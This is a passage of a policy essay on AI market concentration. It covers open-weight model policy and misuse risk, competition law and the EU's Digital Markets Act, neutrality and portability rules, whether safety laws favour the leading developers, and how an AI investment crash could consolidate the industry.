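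The administration backed off and turned to making American open models more competitive. Its August review scheme excluded open models, though the Daily Signal reported that officials were considering adding them. By mid-October the government had still not blacklisted the Chinese developers, but *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) describes narrower measures, such as bans on government purchases. A bill in Congress would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). The question was still open on 2 December, when a software trade group urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, citing lower costs across many industries (Dille, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, 2026).

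### The misuse objection

The most serious argument against open weights is that nobody can take them back. Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that once developers publish a model's weights, they cannot watch for abuse, suspend a criminal's account or stop people from removing the safeguards. When researchers found a way around Fable 5's protections in June, Anthropic could add a new classifier for every customer. If the model's weights had been open, anyone who wanted to misuse it could have kept the old copy.

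Some open-weight models also start with weak safeguards. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) describes a test in which a DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers tried to get around its refusals, compared with 8% for the American models tested. The result applies only to the versions tested. A developer can make a model safer before release, as Moonshot did by weakening Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write exploits, but honest security teams then lose that ability too.

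Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) answers that open-weight systems are not inherently less secure than closed ones. Zuckerberg makes a fuller case, arguing that defenders usually have more compute than criminals, so they can get more out of the same model, and that many people can find and repair flaws in widely used software. He also proposes that developers give the government unfinished versions of new models, so officials can protect critical systems without delaying public release.

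This is persuasive for a large company with a good security team. It is less so for a small utility that takes months to install a security fix, and it doesn't carry over to fields where causing harm is easier than preventing it. Zuckerberg would address biological and chemical risks by controlling dangerous materials, speeding up the development of cures, and adjusting the strategy if harmful cases emerge. But a developer can't recall weights that thousands of people have already downloaded. That is a good reason to test the most capable models thoroughly before publication, and to hold back a model if its tests go badly.

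It is a much weaker reason for a general ban, because criminals would keep their copies while law-abiding clinics and start-ups lost theirs. Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development would push users elsewhere towards Chinese models without slowing China's progress. Restrictions on hosting could have somewhat more effect on the largest models, which need dozens of expensive chips, but they too would mainly burden people who rent those chips openly.

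### How much would the leaders' share fall?

Even the largest public programme under way would hardly change who owns the world's compute. If all seven gigafactories had been running at full size at the end of 2025, the five hyperscalers' share would have been about 66% instead of 71%. The sites will open around 2028, and if the world's stock of compute doubles each year until then, they will hold about 1% of it. The British, American and Indian programmes are smaller still. All these programmes raise the minimum compute available to researchers and start-ups. Only Leicht's project would put a new owner among the leading developers, and Leicht doesn't expect anyone to build it.

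Open weights don't change how chips are distributed, but they spread control over models far more widely than any public programme has. Developers can adapt a published model for a few thousand dollars only because another organisation paid for the original training. Moonshot, Meta and Amazon can each decide to stop publishing models, and their governments can force them to stop. If that happened, everyone would keep the models they had already downloaded, but the capability available to everyone would stop improving while the leading developers continued to advance.

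## Can competition law and access rules make terms fairer?

Governments can make a developer treat its customers better without taking away any of its chips. They can limit which companies it buys, what it bundles, how it treats customers who compete with it, and how hard it makes it for customers to leave. Competition law already covers some of this, but it works slowly and allows many practices that customers would call unfair.

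### What the law already covers

American and European law both let a company become dominant by selling a better product, but they restrict mergers that would weaken competition and some methods a dominant company might use to keep rivals out. CSET's *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* identifies computing, data, models and product distribution as chokepoints where a dominant company could do this.

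An exclusive contract ties up a supplier or customer that rivals need. For several years, OpenAI could develop its models only on Microsoft's cloud. Bundling uses one product to spread another, as when Meta builds its AI assistant into WhatsApp. Self-preference means favouring one's own product on a platform that rivals depend on. EU courts have upheld a finding that Google did this by ranking its own shopping service above competitors'.

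Companies can get much of what a merger offers without buying the other company. When OpenAI's plan to buy the code-editor company Windsurf collapsed, Google paid $2.4 billion to hire Windsurf's chief executive and other key staff and to obtain some of its technology. Another company bought the rest. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) describes such hirings as a way to evade merger review. Authorities can still choose to examine them. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) treated Microsoft's similar deal with Inflection as a merger in 2024, then cleared it.

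American enforcers may be less inclined to scrutinize mergers. According to MacFarlane (2026), in *Paving the way for job losses*, Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee counted 30 mergers above $10 billion in 2025, significantly more than in any of the previous three years, and accuse the Justice Department of "minimal review". The count comes from a partisan report and doesn't show that any of the mergers was unlawful.

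The rules against abuse apply only to companies with a great deal of market power. EU courts presume that a company with half of a market is dominant, and American courts usually require a much larger share. Anthropic's 40% share of enterprise spending is below both thresholds.

Even a dominant company in the United States can usually choose its customers. In *Pacific Bell v. linkLine* (2009), internet providers complained that a telephone company charged them so much for wholesale lines that they could not match its retail price. The Supreme Court rejected the claim because the telephone company had no antitrust duty to sell to them at all. The start-up in the earlier $60-subscription example would probably lose in an American court for the same reason. EU law treats this practice, called a margin squeeze, as an abuse, but the start-up would first have to prove that its supplier is dominant.

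### Where the main actions stand

| Action | Substance | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US study of cloud partnerships | Examined Microsoft's deal with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic | Published in January 2025, with no power to change the deals |
| US search case against Google | Google must share some search data with qualified rivals and give up exclusive distribution contracts | Court order in September 2025, Google's appeal in January 2026 |
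| EU rules for cloud companies | Amazon and Microsoft must make it easier to switch and to move data | Decision on 8 December 2026, six months to comply |
| British rules for search and cloud | Special oversight of Google's search service, and a recommendation to consider it for Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds | Google under oversight since October 2025 |

The American study came from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can demand documents from companies without accusing them of anything. According to Ramzanali and Rajan, the FTC found that a large cloud company had given its own AI partner priority over a start-up for leading chips. This is direct evidence that owning compute can distort open competition, and the FTC would have struggled to discover it without the power to demand documents.

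The search case matters for AI because a chatbot that answers questions about current events needs something like a search engine. The judge declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser and relied mostly on data sharing and limits on contracts. By Allcott and colleagues' estimate, the data would help a large rival such as Bing only a little, though a small search engine could gain more. The EU has a similar data-sharing duty, and eucrim's *Overview of the Latest DMA Developments* describes proceedings to settle, among other things, whether chatbot providers can receive the data.

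The Digital Markets Act (DMA) imposes a list of obligations on the largest digital platforms, or "gatekeepers", without requiring proof of abuse. Cloud companies had escaped these obligations because they sell mainly to businesses, which makes their individual users hard to count. But the European Commission can also designate a company on other evidence, and has now done so. Its *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* cites proprietary technical features that make switching difficult, and argues that heavy investment in AI services reinforces the two companies' position.

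Designated companies must let users move their data continuously and in real time, and may not obstruct switching between software services on their platforms. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover. But *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight* (Kirkwood, 2026) explains that few of the other obligations suit cloud computing. The Commission is still investigating whether the Act can deal with the sector properly. *Amazon and Microsoft ordered to comply with EU’s Big Tech gatekeeper rules* (Foo, 2026) reports that Amazon plans to challenge the decision in court and Microsoft objects that regulators ignored Google Cloud's growing power. Microsoft has a point about AI, because Google owns more AI compute than either company, even though it has only about 14% of the world cloud market, against 28% for Amazon and 21% for Microsoft.

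The Digital Markets Act covers only some AI products. Tech Policy Press' *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes* reports that the Commission decided not to add generative AI to the list of services the Act covers. The Act can still cover AI features inside a gatekeeper's existing product, so it may apply to Gemini's answers in Google Search. It does not apply to a stand-alone chatbot, however popular, unless the chatbot fits a listed category such as search engines or virtual assistants.

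Under Britain's special oversight of Google, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can write rules of conduct specifically for the company. This oversight covers the AI answers in Google's search results, but it did not cover the separate Gemini assistant when Google was designated.

Competition law and access rules both work slowly. The US government sued Google in October 2020 and got its remedy almost five years later, while a frontier model can lose most of its market share within months. *Too little, too late* (Baer and Wheeler, 2026) concludes that after-the-fact enforcement can't keep pace with technology markets. Even the EU's cloud rules, which are meant to apply before harm occurs, will have taken about 19 months from the opening of the investigation to the compliance deadline. Rules written in advance can also miss their target, as when the EU adopted the DMA in 2022, a few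 months before ChatGPT appeared.

### Suppliers beyond the reach of antitrust

The most concentrated parts of the supply chain are mostly outside the power of American competition authorities. An American court can't break up the Dutch company that makes the most advanced lithography machines, or order China to refine gallium on fair terms. Akimitsu argues that governments have to use export controls and industrial policy instead. Nvidia is an exception because it is an American company, so American authorities can investigate it.

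Investment could remove some of these bottlenecks. Gallium is a by-product of aluminium ores, which many countries have, so China's position depends on its refineries rather than its geology. Akimitsu finds that, for all the minerals with reported reserves, geographic concentration is lowest for reserves and highest for refining. Another country can build a refinery, but the refinery may need a subsidy to survive competition from an established low-cost producer. Chip packaging and lithography would be much harder to reproduce because they depend on decades of accumulated expertise.

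### Equal terms for all customers

Ramzanali and Rajan propose a neutrality rule for developers who sell access to their models. A developer could not unreasonably discriminate among similar customers in access, speed, price or quality, and its own products would count as customers. It could still charge more for a faster service, provided that anyone could buy it. It could also refuse to serve criminals, adversarial governments and people who create fraud or security risks. Congress could pass such a rule, the FTC could issue one under its existing powers, a court could impose one as a remedy, or developers could adopt one voluntarily.

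Access rules are centuries old. English courts required innkeepers to accept travellers from at least the fourteenth century. In 1887 Congress banned railways from giving unreasonable preferences, after favoured shippers had received secret rebates for years. Regulators later applied similar duties to telephone companies.

In 2025, Anthropic withdrew access from Windsurf, which had annual revenue of about $100 million and used a version of Claude by default. Anthropic said it did this to save capacity for lasting partnerships, but it also sold a competing coding product. Ramzanali and Rajan write that under the proposed rule, Anthropic could not have cut Windsurf off, charged it more or slowed its service. A court might find the case harder than they do, because a rival was about to buy Windsurf, so it was not obviously "similar" to an independent customer.

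A town in 1887 might have had one railway for decades, whereas Windsurf's users could choose from more than 20 models. Opponents of neutrality rules therefore argue that the threat of a better model discourages every leader from exploiting its customers. Ramzanali and Rajan reply that rapid turnover can produce a "serial monopoly", in which each leader exploits its customers for the few months it is ahead. They also expect small leads to compound, but the evidence so far supports this only weakly. The serial-monopoly argument is stronger, because a new market leader in a few months does little to help a company that loses its main supplier this week.

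Equal terms would not automatically end a margin squeeze. If a developer charges its own app the public price for tokens, the money only moves from one of its accounts to another. Regulators of telephone companies dealt with this through an *imputation test*, which checks whether the company's retail business would lose money if it paid the wholesale price. In the earlier example, a subscriber pays $60 a month and uses 20 million tokens at $5 per million, so the developer's app fails the test by $40. To pass, the developer must cut the token price to $3 per million or raise the subscription to $100. Either change would help a competing start-up, but with the second the subscriber would pay $40 more a month.

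The duty applies only to developers that sell access to outsiders, so a developer could also escape it by no longer selling. This is unlikely to happen soon, because OpenAI and Anthropic need the revenue. But a rule that made outside sales much less profitable would give them one more reason to keep their best models for their own products.

### Separating clouds from models

A stricter proposal would stop one company from owning both the platform and the businesses that depend on it. *After the AI Crash* (2026), a policy paper published through Vanderbilt University, calls for a "Glass-Steagall for AI", named after the 1933 law that separated ordinary banking from dealing in securities. A cloud company with no stake in any model would have no reason to give a start-up lower priority for chips. The paper also recommends utility-style rules and a new regulator.

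Railways again provide a precedent. A 1906 US law barred them from carrying most goods they produced themselves, because a railway that owned coal mines could deny wagons to other mines. In 1984 the US government broke up AT&T so that the owner of the local telephone networks would no longer compete with the long-distance companies that needed those networks.

Separation can raise prices in a way that equal-terms rules avoid. Akimitsu cites a result by the economist Joseph Spengler: two monopolies in a chain charge more than a single integrated one, because each adds its own markup. Suppose a service costs $20 to produce and the number of buyers is 100 minus the price in dollars. An integrated monopolist maximizes its profit by charging $60 and selling 40. If a separate monopolist supplies the computing, it maximizes its profit by charging the seller $60, and the seller then charges customers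 $80. Sales fall to 20. Customers pay a third more, and the two companies together earn less than the integrated one did.

Neither the cloud computing market nor the AI model market is a monopoly, so the real effect would be smaller, and competition at either stage could remove most of it. Lost investment is a more practical worry. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, and Microsoft has also invested billions in OpenAI. A strict ban on such stakes ten years ago might have left Google DeepMind with fewer serious rivals.

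Separating clouds from models would also not help Cursor, whose problem is that a model developer sells its own coding tool. Helping Cursor would require separating models from applications, which are much harder to tell apart. ChatGPT, for example, is both, and hardly anyone wants to buy the model and the application separately.

### Taking data along, and keeping it private

Portability rules make it easier to switch providers. A person could take past conversations, saved instructions and whatever the chatbot has learned about their preferences to a competitor, in a format the competitor's product can read. Mobile phones offer a precedent. Since 2003, American customers have had the right to keep their number when they change company, so they don't have to give everyone they know a new one.

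Portability mostly removes the advantage a developer gains by learning from a user's own data, but it doesn't give a newcomer what an established developer has learned from millions of other people.

How much a business gains from portability depends on how much it spends on AI. If portability halved the $40,000 moving cost in the earlier example, a company that spends $10,000 a month would recover it in three and a half months instead of seven by switching to a model 2.3 times cheaper. A company that spends $1,000 a month would still need 25 months, even with a model five times cheaper. The real saving may be less than half, because much of the work is rewriting prompts and repeating tests, which an exported file can't do. Portability also creates a privacy risk, because a thief with a stolen password could download years of someone's conversations in one file.

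Customers also worry about what a supplier learns from them. *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) proposes barring developers from using their customers' data to build copycat products. American telephone law has had a comparable rule since 1996. A carrier that receives confidential information from another carrier in order to serve it may not use that information for its own marketing. The DMA already bars gatekeepers from using business customers' non-public data to compete with them, and that obligation now extends to Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds.

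A ban on using customers' private data to build competing products would be hard to enforce. Anthropic could tell without Cursor's private data that programmers would pay for a coding agent, and an investigator would find it hard to show where an employee got an idea. Developers also need to see some customer data to catch misuse. A rule could let the security team, but not the product team, read that data and require logs of who looked at what. This would not prevent every leak, but it would make deliberate copying riskier.

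### Do safety rules protect the leaders?

Equal access and safety can conflict. A developer that gives its strongest cybersecurity model only to selected partners is discriminating, perhaps for a good reason. Neutrality proposals allow for this with a security exception, but a developer that wanted to hurt a competitor would also cite "security" or "capacity", so someone outside the company would have to be able to check the claim.

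Critics complain more broadly that safety regulation itself keeps newcomers out. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner accuses Anthropic of wanting a "protective moat" of federal rules. The Civitas Institute adds that heavy regulation may lock in today's training and testing methods even if better and safer ones come along. In August 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned that people frightened of AI risk might give up too much liberty for safety and leave control in a few hands (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*). Axios reports that a month later Altman backed Anthropic's Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown.

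The cost of paperwork is the easiest part to assess. If a safety framework, incident reporting and an audit together cost $10 million a year, a start-up with $20 million in annual revenue would spend half of it on them. A company with $500 million would spend 2%, and Anthropic, at its October rate of $81 billion a year, would spend about 0.01%. Without an exemption for smaller companies, a rule requiring all three would favour the leaders.

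The main American state AI laws have a size threshold. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). They must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers only developers who have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, and its heaviest duties apply only above the same $500 million in revenue. Illinois's strictest requirement, an annual independent audit from 2028, applies only to large frontier developers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

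The claim that these three laws entrench the largest developers is therefore weak. A university group, a start-up adapting an open-weight model and a clinic that rents one are all well below the thresholds. The compute threshold may even exempt too much, since Kaplan reports that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. New York's penalty for a first violation is at most $1 million, or about six and a half minutes of Anthropic's revenue. Companies growing past $500 million in revenue have the most reason to complain, because they take on the full duties while still much smaller than the leaders.

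*How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) reports critics' fear that a slowdown would consolidate the leaders' power just as others are trying to catch up. Whether it would depends on who has to slow down. Suppose a follower is three months behind the leader, and the slowdown halves the pace of every developer it covers.

| Who slows to half speed | What happens to the follower |
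|---|---|
| Nobody | Stays three months behind |
| Only the leaders | Catches up after six months |
| Everyone | The gap in capability stays the same but now takes six months to cross |

The critics are right about the table's last row but wrong about its middle row. A slowdown that applies only to the leaders helps the followers, though by less than the table indicates if the followers rely on distilling the leaders' newest models. It could still entrench the leaders if the government enforced it through licences that newcomers struggled to get, or if the leaders stopped selling new models but kept using them in-house.

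Amodei's more detailed plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), contains both kinds of rule. It would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This would weaken the research feedback loop that might otherwise let a leader pull further ahead of its rivals. But the plan would also let the government block risky training, which a newcomer without lawyers or contacts in Washington may find harder to deal with than Anthropic would. Axios reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture".

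Defenders of pacing answer that unlimited competition has drawbacks too, and the market figures support them. If a frontier model's share halves every twelve weeks, a developer that spends six extra weeks testing a new model while the old one stays on sale loses about 29% of the old model's share. So each developer has a strong reason to cut testing short, even if all of them would prefer to take longer.

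Competition law makes it harder for developers to agree privately to slow down, because an agreement among rivals to delay their products looks a lot like a cartel. Developers who want such an agreement therefore have good reason to ask for a law, whatever other motives they have. The fairest law would bind companies above a high threshold, have public conditions, and cover models used in-house as well as those on sale.

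### If the boom ends in a crash

Investors in the nineteenth-century railway boom built far more track than traffic could pay for. The industry consolidated after the financial panic of 1873, and by the early 1900s seven financial groups controlled two thirds of American railway mileage, according to Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that an AI crash could similarly let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first.

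OpenAI and Anthropic are more exposed to a crash than the largest companies because they have been spending far more than they earn and depend on investors. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft have large profits from other businesses and could afford to buy when nobody else can. The AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* also makes the point that they can survive short-term losses. A crash might therefore remove the two strongest challengers to the older technology companies and leave customers with fewer sellers of frontier models.

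Merger law is weakest in a crash. If firms with shares of a% and b% merge, the HHI rises by 2ab. If the leader in the first section's imaginary industry, with 48%, bought the smallest developer, with 12%, the index would rise by 1,152 points, from 3,280 to 4,432. American merger guidelines presume that a deal is harmful if it adds more than 100 points in a highly concentrated market. But a company can defend a purchase by showing that its target is failing and has no other reasonable buyer. In a crash, many targets would be failing and most other buyers would be short of money.

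Nandlall (2026), in *What will an AI crash look like?*, compares the AI boom with the telecoms bust that followed the late 1990s, and suggests that utilities and infrastructure funds could also buy assets cheaply. That would spread ownership of data centres, but it would not give the new owners a frontier model. *After the AI Crash* proposes that Congress turn stranded data centres into a public cloud.

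A government that wants to do this should move quickly. Railway track and optical fibre stayed useful for decades, but if new chips give 1.4 times as much computing per dollar each year, a three-year-old chip provides only about 36% as much computing per dollar of its original price as a new one. The buildings and grid connections would keep their value for longer. So would the open-weight models that companies had already published, and no buyer could take those off the market. Princeton CITP suggests these models could be the most useful things left from the boom.
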